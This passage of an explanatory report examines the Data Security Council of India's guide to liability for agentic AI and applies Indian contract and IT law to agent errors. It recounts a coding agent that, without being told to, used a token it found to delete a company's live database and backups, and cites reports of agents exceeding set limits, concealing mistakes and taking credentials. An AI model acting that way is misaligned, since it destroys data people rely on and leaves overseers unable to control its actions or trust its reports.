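# The Data Security Council of India's Guide to Liability for Agentic AI

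## What is the guide, and why was it issued?

The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body for data protection and cyber security, released a guide to liability for agentic AI on 30 October 2026. Agentic AI refers to systems, called AI agents, that pursue a goal by choosing and taking steps themselves, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. The guide addresses a question facing companies in India that use AI agents: who bears the consequences when an agent acts on its own and something goes wrong? Often no single company made the whole agent. One firm developed the model, another connected it to a customer database, a third rents out the computers, and a fourth uses the agent in its business.

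According to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026), DSCI's guide explains how established, binding legal doctrines apply to autonomous systems with several vendors, but proposes no new standards. It also maps how responsibility is divided among the companies that supply and use these systems.

The guide is a discussion paper. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a live text that DSCI plans to update from time to time and on which it welcomes comments from industry. Companies and judges don't have to follow it, but the legal doctrines it describes, such as those of contract law, still bind companies. Business Standard wrote that the guide could go a long way in determining who bears responsibility when an agent goes rogue, which seems too strong for a non-binding paper.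 It may still influence negotiations if buyers and sellers of agents borrow its categories when they draft their contracts.

The full text of the guide is not available, only press coverage of it. DSCI's *Policy Advocacy* page did not list the guide on 3 December 2026, and searches turned up no copy elsewhere. Rediff and Deccan Chronicle's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide for Agentic AI* (2026) carry the same story from the news agency PTI, and Business Standard's article shares whole phrases with it, so all three probably drew on one announcement. Business Standard also quotes passages from the guide, which are the closest available substitute for the full text.

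### The Data Security Council of India

DSCI is an offshoot of Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, which has more than 3,200 member companies. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *A Self-Regulatory Initiative in Data Security and Privacy Protection* (2007) reported that Nasscom was setting up DSCI as a self-regulatory organisation to promote, monitor and enforce privacy standards for IT and outsourcing companies. DSCI's *About us* page now describes it as a not-for-profit industry body and think tank, and lists its means as policy advocacy, thought leadership, training and outreach, but does not list enforcement.

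DSCI is not a regulator and has no power to fine a company or order an agent offline. By contrast, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, is a regulator. On 31 July 2026 it issued cyber security directions for commercial banks that took effect immediately, and DSCI wrote a brief explaining them.

DSCI's *Annual Report 2025-26* lists 381 DSCI members and another 208 joint members of Nasscom and DSCI. DSCI's *Become a Corporate Member* page lists 145 security vendors and 132 IT services companies, which together make up about half of the members listed there. Another 79 are banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the rest include manufacturers, energy companies, retailers and hospitals. Nasscom nominates three of DSCI's nine directors, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology nominates one, and the other five are independent. Some directors hold senior posts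 at Tata Consultancy Services, Cisco, HDFC Group and the National Stock Exchange.

DSCI's funding comes from a similar mix. Its *Stakeholders & Partners* page names Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, HDFC Bank and the IT ministry among the funders of its programmes in recent years. DSCI therefore represents, and takes money from, both companies that sell AI and companies that buy it. This gives it a reason to prefer spreading a loss over placing all of it on sellers or on buyers. The guide thus comes from an interested party, although nothing published links a sponsor to any particular wording in it.

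Much of DSCI's policy work consists of gathering its members' views and submitting them to government consultations. In July 2025, it responded to a paper on AI from the securities regulator, SEBI, by asking for clear definitions, rules proportionate to risk and a reporting duty that would begin only above a threshold. In 2026, the year it released the guide, DSCI told the Reserve Bank that the bank's draft guidance on managing the risks of AI models had gaps, including the accountability of third-party vendors and weak provision for kill switches and incident reports. The guide, as reported by Business Standard, argues for a "proportionate" approach to liability, a recurring theme in DSCI's earlier submissions.

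The guide's loose legal status also has a precedent in DSCI's June 2025 guidance on writing an enterprise AI policy. DSCI let each organisation decide whether to adopt the suggestions in that guidance, and said it would update them as it learned more. It offered the document "for information purposes only" and disclaimed liability for errors or omissions.

### Agents, value chains and liability

An agent differs from older software in how much it decides. Legal60's *Agentic AI Practical Approaches to Liability under Indian Law*, by the Indian law firm Poovayya & Co., gives the example of someone who connects an email account and a calendar to an agent and tells it to arrange meetings within a certain period. The person sets the goal, and the agent decides whom to write to first, which slots to offer and what to say. An ordinary automation follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand.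 *Agentic AI* (2026), by the international law firm Clifford Chance, also distinguishes agents from generative AI that mainly answers prompts. For example, a customer support agent may check an account, reset the password and write to the customer without a member of staff being involved.

A flight booking shows how several companies can be involved in one agent's mistake. Suppose a travel company in Pune offers its customers an agent that finds and buys tickets. A *model provider* developed the language model, and an *integrator*, a service company that assembles models, tools and data into a working agent, built the system. A third firm supplies the flight search tool, and everything runs on a fourth firm's cloud. A customer asks for a seat on 5 November. The agent passes the date to the search tool as 5/11, the tool reads it in the American order as 11 May, and the agent buys a non-refundable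 ticket. By the time the customer notices, a new ticket costs ₹18,000.

The companies that contribute to this agent, from the model provider to the travel company, are its *value chain*. The travel company is the *user organisation*, the enterprise that uses the agent in its own business. Many laws and papers call it the deployer. The customer also uses the agent but is not part of the value chain. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. *Recourse* is the right of a company that has paid for a loss to recover some of it from another company in the chain. If the travel company has to pay the customer ₹18,000 in compensation, that is a liability. If it then recovers ₹10,000 from the integrator through recourse, it bears the remaining ₹8,000 itself.

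Responsibility for a task is also different from legal liability. The integrator may have been responsible for checking that the parts agreed on a date format, and the travel company for asking the customer to confirm before paying, but that doesn't settle who owes money. For that, a court needs a legal ground, such as a broken contract or carelessness, and in most claims for compensation, a loss as well. If the customer had spotted the wrong month while the ticket could still be cancelled for free, the integrator would have failed at the same task, but nobody would owe anything. Conversely, an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed, even if the employer did nothing careless.

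Coverage of the guide can blur the distinction. PTI's story has "liability" in its headline but describes how companies should allocate "accountability and responsibility". A report that responsibility lies with some group of companies does not mean that a court would make them pay. A map of responsibilities is still useful, because a court deciding whether a company was careless will want to know what the company was supposed to do. In the flight example, the court would have to look at the work of three or four firms before it could decide.

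### Why the question came up in 2026

Lawyers were advising companies on the subject well before October. Clifford Chance published its note in February 2026, warning in the subtitle of a liability gap "your contracts may not cover", and Poovayya & Co. wrote specifically about Indian law. Such notes are partly advertising. They show that law firms expected demand for advice, but not how many companies took it.

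Meanwhile, Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that enterprises were limiting what agents could do and which systems they could reach, and deciding when a person had to step in. It cites a survey of 500 enterprises by the Indian IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and 16 per cent had deployed agents across the whole enterprise. Only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS attributed this caution to weak governance, poor access to data, a lack of accountability and worries about cyber security.

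Those figures need caution because the respondents were enterprises around the world, not specifically Indian companies, and Infosys has a business interest in helping clients deploy AI. The figures also don't separate fear of lawsuits from fear of hacking or poor results. But they fit what people in the industry told the newspaper. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI said the main challenge is designing agents so that a wrong decision does limited damage, for instance by using several specialised agents instead of one with access to everything. Vineet Moroney of the software firm Xoriant said errors stay contained when an agent works in a process where each input has one correct output, and rise when the work is done by a language model, which may answer the same input differently each time.

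Recent incidents also made it harder for a board to treat an agent's departure from its instructions as a remote possibility. Rediff's report on the guide cites one from July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent acted outside the limits its developer had set. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, including concealing mistakes and obtaining credentials without authorisation, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). These reports are weak evidence of what such mistakes cost in India, because they concern a foreign developer's models and do not describe an Indian business paying for an agent's mistake.

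The problem is worse in India because the country is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", as Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard. The firm that an injured customer in India turns to will therefore often not be the model's developer and will have no way to inspect how the model works. Whether that firm can recover any money may depend on terms that a foreign supplier wrote.

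The law offered companies principles but few worked answers. Lawyers writing in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a practice guide, say India deals with AI mainly by extending conventional legal principles to it, an approach that the government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 also take. They expect more AI-specific obligations in time. *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, puts liability first in a list of five contested issues, on the ground that no settled framework allocates responsibility across an agent's value chain. These descriptions are compatible, since a court can apply ordinary contract law to the Pune travel company even though the company's lawyers may have little basis for predicting how the loss would be divided between it, the integrator and the maker of the search tool.

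DSCI presents the guide as help with that practical difficulty. Its chief executive, Vinayak Godse, said the aim was to move discussion of AI governance and safety "from principle to practice", and that organisations need instruments they can implement. DSCI also wants to speed up the responsible adoption of AI, so the guide is partly an attempt to reassure hesitant companies. But DSCI warns them that AI reaches a business by many routes, including browsers and features in software the business already uses, and that a company may be accountable for a risk it didn't know it had taken on. Godse added that AI will bring risks nobody can yet anticipate, so any framework has to remain open to change.

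## Among which companies does the guide divide responsibility?

DSCI's map covers six kinds of company: organisations that use agents, integrators and other service firms, product companies (including startups), makers of tools and frameworks, suppliers of cloud computing and other infrastructure, and model providers. Business Standard, however, writes that responsibility lies with five groups "besides the model providers". DSCI may treat model providers as a sixth group, or it may place them outside the set of companies that "bring AI into use". Leaving them out would be a serious omission. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the gaps in liability for AI agents are widest for model developers. But DSCI probably includes them, since the guide, as quoted in Business Standard, treats ownership and control of the model as important in determining liability.

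### What each group controls

The press reports list the groups but not what DSCI says each one should do. The work such companies usually do gives some idea, as does the Pune travel company's mistake, in which an agent bought a non-refundable ticket for 11 May instead of 5 November.

A user organisation decides what job the agent gets, which accounts and data it can reach, how much it can spend and when a person has to approve a step. It also knows its own business. The travel company knows that some of its tickets are non-refundable, which the model provider has no reason to know. A user organisation usually can't see why the model produced a particular answer, but it can limit the damage from a wrong one. If the travel company had asked the customer to confirm the date before paying, the customer could have caught the error, whichever supplier caused it.

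Integrators are responsible for the connections between parts. The language model and the search tool may each have worked as documented, and the only fault may be in the date passed between them. The integrator may be the only company that has seen all the parts run together, and a test booking for 5 November would have exposed the problem. But unless the client pays it to keep monitoring the system after the handover, its knowledge goes out of date when a supplier changes the model or a tool.

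Product companies sell the same agent, or software containing an agent, to many customers. They choose the model, write the agent's standing instructions and set its default permissions. They also see failures across all their customers. If resellers for three airlines have complained about swapped dates, the product company knows about a danger that a fourth reseller has no way to discover.

However, a product company may have less control over its product than its customers assume. When SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor, on 14 August 2026, OpenAI used a change-of-control clause to end its agreement with Cursor. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, according to the website The State of AI. A business that had tested Cursor with an OpenAI model would have had to test it again with another model.

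Tools are the services an agent calls on, such as the flight search, and frameworks are the software that developers use to run an agent's steps in order. The maker of a tool decides which requests it accepts. The search tool could have rejected "5/11" and required the month to be written out, but it could not have detected that the customer wanted November, because 11 May is also a valid travel date. The maker of a framework is even further removed from the booking, and may not know who uses its software if it gives it away, but it can supply sensible defaults, such as a log of every step and a pause before payments.

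Cloud providers control computers, storage, access keys and often backups. They are well placed to make a deletion reversible or to restrict what a stolen key can do, but they can't easily judge whether an agent has booked the right flight. Model providers control training and testing, which affects how often a model guesses when a request is ambiguous or takes a step nobody asked for. They know more than anyone else about a model's general weaknesses, but very little about the systems each customer connects to it.

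One company can fill several of these roles. Google and Microsoft, for example, sell cloud services, models and finished products. Other documents divide the roles differently. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened a group from government, academia and industry that produced a discussion paper on liability for agents. According to the policy consultancy Access Partnership, the paper separates the provider of an "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates an agent's steps, from a company that runs it for clients. By contrast, India's AI Governance Guidelines, as summarised in Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), refer to developers, deployers and users.

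An integrator is hard to place in the government's simpler classification because it develops the agent but not the model, and may also run the agent for its client. DSCI's classification gives integrators their own category, which suits a country with a large IT services industry. However, with more categories, companies have more boundaries to argue about.

### How AI enters a company

A company may not know which of these suppliers it has. DSCI says AI can enter a business through browsers, copilots, generative AI in enterprise software, and AI models and tools. Business Standard reports that DSCI considers each route to raise its own liability question and to need separate examination. The article doesn't specify the questions, but the routes differ in how much choice the company had and what agreements it signed.

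An employee can start using a browser with a built-in agent without telling anyone. The agent may act inside websites where the employee is already logged in, including the company's payroll or customer record systems. The employer may have no contract with the browser's maker beyond terms that the employee clicked through. A dispute would probably begin with whether the employee was allowed to use the browser for work and whether the employer had taken any steps to prevent its use.

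Copilots are AI assistants that help employees with work such as drafting emails or writing code. If an employee reads and accepts each suggestion, a court can examine how carefully the employee did so. That becomes harder when the same product carries out whole tasks, because the employee may see only the result.

AI features in business software create a different problem because a vendor can add them to a product that the customer bought years ago. Clifford Chance warns that many companies run agents under older contracts written for passive, predictable software, and vendors release new capabilities faster than the contracts change. For example, an accounting program that used to flag duplicate invoices might begin to cancel them. The customer's contract may guarantee the program's availability and security but include nothing about wrongly cancelled invoices.

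A company that buys models and tools and assembles its own agent makes the most deliberate choice. It can negotiate terms and run tests before launch, but it takes on work that an integrator or a product company would otherwise do. DSCI believes that hosting the model itself adds further liability.

DSCI's warning about unknown exposure means that the user organisation has to find out what AI it already uses. That seems right for software on its own machines. It is less fair when a vendor switched on a feature without clear notice, because only the vendor knew about it.

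### What are "decision spaces"?

Business Standard's report uses the phrase "decision spaces" twice without defining it. In a passage on hosting in the guide, DSCI links ownership of the decision spaces to legal responsibility for how an agent behaves. Godse separately said that organisations need "clear decision spaces and instruments they can actually implement".

The phrase most likely means the range of choices that an agent may make without asking a person. The Pune company could let its agent choose any flight under ₹20,000 and hold a seat, but require the customer to approve payment. In Godse's remark, the phrase could also mean the decisions that belong to each company in the value chain. For example, a contract could let the integrator decide when to install a new model version and let the travel company decide whether the agent can issue refunds. A company using the phrase in a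 contract would have to define it.

Hogan Lovells' *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents* explains a similar term from the Singapore paper, "action space", which depends on the tools an agent can use and affects how much harm it can do. An agent's action space can include much more than it is permitted to do. For example, an agent that holds the password to a payment account can make payments even if its instructions forbid them. A gap like this between what an agent could do and what it was permitted to do led to one of the best-known agent failures of 2026.

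### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database that its customers relied on, along with the backups stored beside it. ThePrint reported on a paper that refers to the incident when discussing who is liable across an AI value chain.

The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the company was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an API token, which works like a password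 for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

Railway confirmed the central events. In the company's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, although nobody had told it to delete a database. The post does not identify the agent or its model. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), included no reply from either. The evidence that those two companies were involved therefore comes mainly from Crane, so the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page describes the agent as "reportedly" running Claude.

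| Company | Place on DSCI's map | What it controlled | Who described its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | User organisation | The agent's task, the stored token, any separate backups | Crane; Railway confirmed the token |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Product company | The agent's standing instructions and approval checks | Crane |
| Anthropic | Model provider | The training of Claude Opus 4.6 | Crane |
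| Railway | Cloud provider, and tool provider through its API | The token's powers, the deletion process, its own backups | Crane and Railway |

The chain extends beyond these four. Railway relied on Google Cloud, which took it offline on 20 May 2026 by blocking its account. The Pragmatic Engineer noted this when it republished its 2024 article *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. Nothing suggests that Google had any part in the April deletion. The car rental firms, for which PocketOS was a product company, were at the other end of the chain. They had no dealings with the agent, but Crane wrote that on the Saturday morning customers were arriving to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were.

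Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane said that PocketOS had created it to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything, and that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, but conceded that its process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. By both accounts, PocketOS stored a powerful token where an agent could find it, and Railway had made it easy to create one by mistake.

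Crane's first post also overstated the permanent loss, because Crane wrote it before Railway recovered the data. At the time, Crane believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway had other copies offsite, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane confirmed the recovery. The temporary loss still caused disruption, and Crane described spending a day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

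The best evidence of a preventable failure concerns Railway's deletion process. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway knew about this difference, apparently before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for a copy of data from before 13 April, and a Railway employee answered that the 48-hour window did not cover the API. The employee also quoted a warning from Railway's documentation that the command was permanent, so PocketOS could have known too, but only by looking up a command it never meant to use.

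After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* took Railway's post as an apparent admission of some fault. But a company can improve a product after an accident without having broken any legal duty. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* put more of the blame on PocketOS for using the agent against live infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with Crane's statement that the task was in staging, unless TechSpot meant that the agent could reach the live system, which it plainly could.

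The case against Cursor and Anthropic is harder to assess. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but does not establish whether they covered a direct call to another company's API. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what led to its earlier output. The rule it quoted was also about commands in git, a system for tracking changes to code, and the agent deleted a Railway volume, which is not a git command. A court would want the logs, the full instructions and Cursor's settings.

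Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which places the problem on PocketOS's side. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the word "rogue" leaves out how a system acquired the power to do harm. PocketOS stored the token and Railway's system gave the token that power, so the label doesn't help divide responsibility between the two companies.

### Is the choice between user and supplier a false one?

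DSCI argues against treating liability as a choice between the user organisation and a supplier further up the chain. According to Business Standard, DSCI says such a choice would be "legally flawed", "technically inaccurate" and "commercially paralysing", and would damage the level playing field. The article gives little of DSCI's reasoning.

The PocketOS case supports the technical objection. Either a token limited to web domains or an approval check that the agent could not bypass would have stopped the deletion. A 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Different companies controlled these safeguards, so naming any one company as the sole cause would be inaccurate.

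The commercial objections are plausible but less certain. If buyers bore every loss, cautious ones might refuse to use agents, and if suppliers did, they might raise prices or withdraw from risky uses. "Paralysing" is a strong word, since businesses already buy software under contracts that leave most of the risk with one side. The mention of a level playing field may be about startups, which could not absorb a large claim as easily as Microsoft could. In that case the concern is ability to pay rather than fault.

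More than one company can be liable for the same loss, as the legal objection says. But an injured person needs someone who can be found and made to pay, and dividing responsibility among six groups doesn't provide that. According to Access Partnership, the Singapore paper concludes that claimants will have serious practical difficulty proving what went wrong, who was responsible and whether the harm was foreseeable. For instance, a car rental firm could hardly have known about Railway's token settings before Crane and Railway wrote about them.

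In the Pune booking, a court might decide that the travel company was responsible for ₹9,000 of the customer's ₹18,000 loss, the integrator for ₹6,000 and the search tool's maker for ₹3,000. If each company owed only its own share, the customer would have to pursue all three, and would probably give up the ₹3,000 if the tool's maker was abroad. If the customer could instead recover the full ₹18,000 from the travel company, the suppliers would still be responsible for their shares, but the travel company would have to seek the other ₹9,000 from them. It would also bear the risk that a supplier couldn't pay, or that a contract capped what the supplier owed.

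DSCI's argument is therefore sound on how companies should divide a loss among themselves. It doesn't settle whom the customer can sue for the whole amount, and the press reports don't show whether the guide addresses that.

DSCI also has an interest in this framing, since it represents both sellers and buyers of AI, and each side can blame the other if no company has to pay first. The best reply is that legislators, who don't sell AI agents, have reached a similar view. A 2026 report by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, finds that EU law and recent American state laws also recognise several actors in an AI system and allocate responsibility according to control and influence.

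But the same report describes EU measures that ease the difficulty shared responsibility creates for claimants. They give claimants rights to obtain evidence and, in some cases, let a court presume that a defect caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. Press coverage of DSCI's guide mentions no comparable help for injured customers.

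## When does Indian contract or negligence law hold a company liable for its AI agent?

Press coverage, including Business Standard's report, doesn't specify which legal doctrines DSCI's guide applies to agents or how DSCI interprets them. In general Indian law, contract and negligence matter most when a company's agent causes a loss. Contract law covers the company's promises, including any that its agent made in its name. Negligence, which is part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), covers losses that the company causes by failing to take reasonable care, and it can protect people who have no contract with the company.

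By mid-2026, Indian courts had given little guidance on when contract or negligence law makes a company liable for its AI agent. In April, Menezes (2026) wrote in *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms* that they had yet to rule definitively on liability for AI. In May, the Mumbai firm ANA Law Group reported in Chambers that it had found no judicial decision on how tort law applies to AI products. The Indian AI cases it lists concern copyright in training data and celebrities' rights over cloned voices and faked images. Lawyers therefore have to work from statutes written for human agents and simpler programs, and from foreign judgments, which an Indian court may find persuasive but doesn't have to follow.

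### Why software can't be an agent in law

Section 182 of the Indian Contract Act 1872 defines an agent as a "person" employed to act for someone else or to represent them in dealings with outsiders. Whoever the agent acts for is called the *principal*. A shop manager who orders stock in the owner's name is an agent, and the owner, as principal, has to pay for it. Indian law treats companies as persons, so a company can also be an agent, but software is neither a human being nor a company. ANA Law Group therefore writes in Chambers that the definition does not apply to AI systems, and that the law attributes their actions to whoever deploys them.

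Poovayya & Co., in Legal60, also conclude that AI agents can't be legal agents, but on the ground that an agent must be an adult of sound mind. That overstates section 184 of the Contract Act, under which "any person may become an agent" as between the principal and third persons. The obstacle for software is that an agent must be a "person". Age and soundness of mind matter only to whether the agent has to answer to the principal. If a shopkeeper sends a 15-year-old to collect goods on credit, the shopkeeper owes the supplier the price but can't hold the teenager to an agent's duties.

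Section 184 lets someone who can't be held liable create obligations for a principal, and an AI agent is in roughly that position. A court that wanted to treat software like an agent could find support for doing so in the statute.

A company that uses an AI agent instead of a human one loses its claim against the agent. Under section 211, a human agent who departs from the principal's directions must compensate the principal for any resulting loss, and section 212 requires the agent to use reasonable diligence and skill. When software departs from the company's directions, the company has to seek compensation from the firms that supplied it, under whatever contracts it has with them.

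The Pune travel company may itself be its customers' agent, since it books seats on their instructions, but that depends on its terms. If it is, section 211 applies to it directly. The customer told it to buy a seat for 5 November and it bought one for 11 May, so it must make good the loss, whether a clerk or a language model swapped the day and the month.

### Whose message is it?

*The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), or IT Act, is more useful for dealings with outsiders, such as the airline that sold the ticket. Section 10A prevents a contract from being unenforceable solely because the parties made their offer or acceptance electronically. The section took effect on 27 October 2009, according to a footnote in *Section 10A of The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000). An electronic contract can still fail for other reasons, such as an illegal purpose, and section 10A does not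 determine who the parties are.

Section 11 of the IT Act attributes an electronic record to its "originator" if the sender was the originator, a person with authority to act for the originator, or "an information system programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically". Section 2 defines the originator as a person who sends or generates a message or causes one to be sent, but excludes intermediaries such as telecom companies and web hosts. When the Pune company's agent sends a booking request, the company has caused that message to be sent, so the airline can treat the request as the company's own.

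The section's wording leaves some room for dispute, but the better reading is that it applies when a company sets up a system to send orders without a person's approval, which is what "automatically" suggests. The section does not require anyone to have foreseen each order. A company might argue that a language model is trained rather than programmed, and that nobody programmed it to buy a ticket for May. On that reading, the airline would bear the risk of software it cannot inspect, and the travel company could keep its agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones.

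The phrase "by or on behalf of" fits an integrator that builds an agent for a client. It fits less well when a company sells the same agent to thousands of customers, because that company wrote the software for its own business. But a customer that connects a payment account and writes the agent's instructions has arguably done part of the programming. The hardest case is a browser agent that an employee installs without permission. The employer had no part in setting it up, so a supplier would probably have to show that the employee had authority to place orders, or appeared to.

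Under Section 12 of the IT Act, a company can stipulate that its electronic orders bind it only once it receives an acknowledgement. But unless it also specifies the acknowledgement's form, an automated reply counts, and the airline's system may send one within a second. To catch errors, a person has to check the order before the agent sends it.

Attribution under section 11 doesn't settle liability for every kind of harm. The deletion command in the PocketOS case was also an electronic message, and attributing it to PocketOS would not by itself make PocketOS liable to the car rental firms. The firms would still need to show that PocketOS broke a promise or failed to take care.

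### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the travel company tells its agent never to pay more than ₹20,000 for a seat, and the agent pays ₹26,000. If a human buyer had done this, the starting point would be sections 227 and 228 of the Contract Act. The principal has to honour only the authorised part of a deal if it can be separated from the rest, and may refuse the whole deal if it can't. In the Act's illustration, a buyer authorised to buy 500 sheep buys 500 sheep and 200 lambs for a single price of 6,000 rupees, and the principal may repudiate the whole transaction.

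Under Section 237, a principal must honour an unauthorised deal if the principal's own words or conduct led the other party to believe that the agent had authority. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. In one illustration, an owner sends goods to a seller with instructions not to sell below a fixed price. The owner must honour a sale at a lower price if the buyer didn't know about the instructions.

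Section 237 doesn't apply directly to software, because it too refers to an "agent", but the reason for the rule still applies. The owner of the goods made it look as if the seller could set the price, and the buyer couldn't have known otherwise. Similarly, the travel company gave its AI agent a working payment account and connected it to a booking system, and the airline cannot see the ₹20,000 limit in the agent's instructions. In an article for Chambers, Rajat Sethi and Deborshi Barat of the Indian law firm S&R Associates suggest that principles of agency could make users responsible for what a system does within the authority they gave it. Apparent authority would also cover some purchases outside that authority.

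The airline may not need the analogy. Under section 11 of the IT Act, a message sent by someone else counts as the originator's only if that person had authority to send it. The clause on automatic systems has no such condition. Read literally, it attributes the ₹26,000 order to the travel company even though the agent broke the limit. The company would then have less protection when its software exceeds its authority than when its clerk does.

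The company's best answer is that a system that breaks its limits is not operating as programmed. This would be more convincing if the limit was a block in the payment system that failed than if it was a sentence in the agent's instructions, because language models do not follow instructions reliably. The company would also have a good defence to an apparent authority argument if the other side could see that something was wrong. For example, a furniture supplier that received an order for 4,000 chairs from a firm of 40 people, and shipped them before anyone could object, would struggle to show that it believed the order was genuine.

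An agent can cause harm without breaking any instruction. Poovayya & Co. imagine that Company B uses an agent built by Company A to divide its budget among online advertising campaigns. The agent concludes that none of the campaigns works and cancels them all, and B loses users before it notices. Because the agent arguably acted within its discretion, B would struggle to convince the websites carrying its adverts that the cancellations were unauthorised. Its better claim would be against A and would depend on what A had promised.

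A company can also become liable through its later conduct. Under sections 196 and 197 of the Contract Act, a principal may *ratify* an unauthorised act, meaning accept it after the event, and can do so by conduct. In one of the Act's illustrations, a person resells goods that someone else bought for them without authority. By analogy, if a firm's AI agent orders too many laptops and the firm hands them out to its staff, it would find it hard to refuse to pay. Section 198 protects a company that hasn't yet discovered the order, because nobody can ratify an act without knowing the material facts.

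### Mistakes in contracts made by algorithms

A company might instead admit that an order was its own but argue that the order was a mistake. The leading decision on mistakes in contracts between computer programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. B2C2, a trading firm, used the exchange through its own software. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program to match. The program lost access to prices elsewhere and stopped supplying the exchange with normal orders. Six days later, the exchange's system calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might not be able to repay their loans, so it automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software had offered that price, which was about 10 bitcoin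 per ether, some 250 times the market rate. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it as a fallback so that the software would have a price even when the market was empty. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. No human had known that the trades would take place or at what price, but the contracts were still valid because the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had accepted what those algorithms did, at least within their programmed limits.

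To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the program and the moment of the trade. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and in order to profit from that, and found that he hadn't. Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had objected that nobody can attribute to a programmer knowledge of a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind. Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented and would have let Quoine undo trades that any reasonable trader would at once have recognised as an error.

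*Quoine* supports holding a company to contracts that its software makes without human involvement. Its treatment of mistakes is harder to apply to AI agents, because the majority relied on B2C2's software being "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input. There may also be no single programmer whose intentions explain a purchase, since the model provider's engineers probably do not know that the Pune travel company exists.

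However, the Singapore Court of Appeal also considered what "the person running the algorithm" learns before the contract is made, and a user organisation fits that description. If the travel company saw in its logs that the agent kept buying tickets an airline had mispriced by a factor of a hundred, and left it running to profit from the error, a court could treat the company as knowing about the mistake.

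An Indian company would also find it hard to escape a contract that its own agent made in error. Under section 22 of the Contract Act, a contract is not voidable merely because one party was mistaken about a fact. The airline that sold the Pune company a seat for 11 May sold exactly what the agent requested, so the company would have to pay for it.

The customer is in a better position, because a claim for breach of contract doesn't normally require proof of carelessness. If the travel company promised a seat on 5 November and didn't deliver one, the customer doesn't have to explain how the error happened. Section 73 allows compensation for losses that arise naturally from the breach, or that both sides knew were likely when they made the contract, but not for remote ones. That would cover the ₹18,000 replacement ticket, but probably not a business deal that the customer lost by missing a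 meeting, unless the travel company knew about it. A court must also consider what the customer could have done to limit the loss. If a new ticket cost ₹9,000 when the customer noticed the error, and the customer waited a week while the price doubled, the claim might be worth only ₹9,000.

### Negligence

People who have no contract with a company need another ground to sue it. The drivers who arrived to collect their cars after the PocketOS deletion had booked with rental firms and had no agreement with PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. To hold any of those companies liable in negligence, they would have to prove the four elements Menezes lists: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage.

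#### Duty of care

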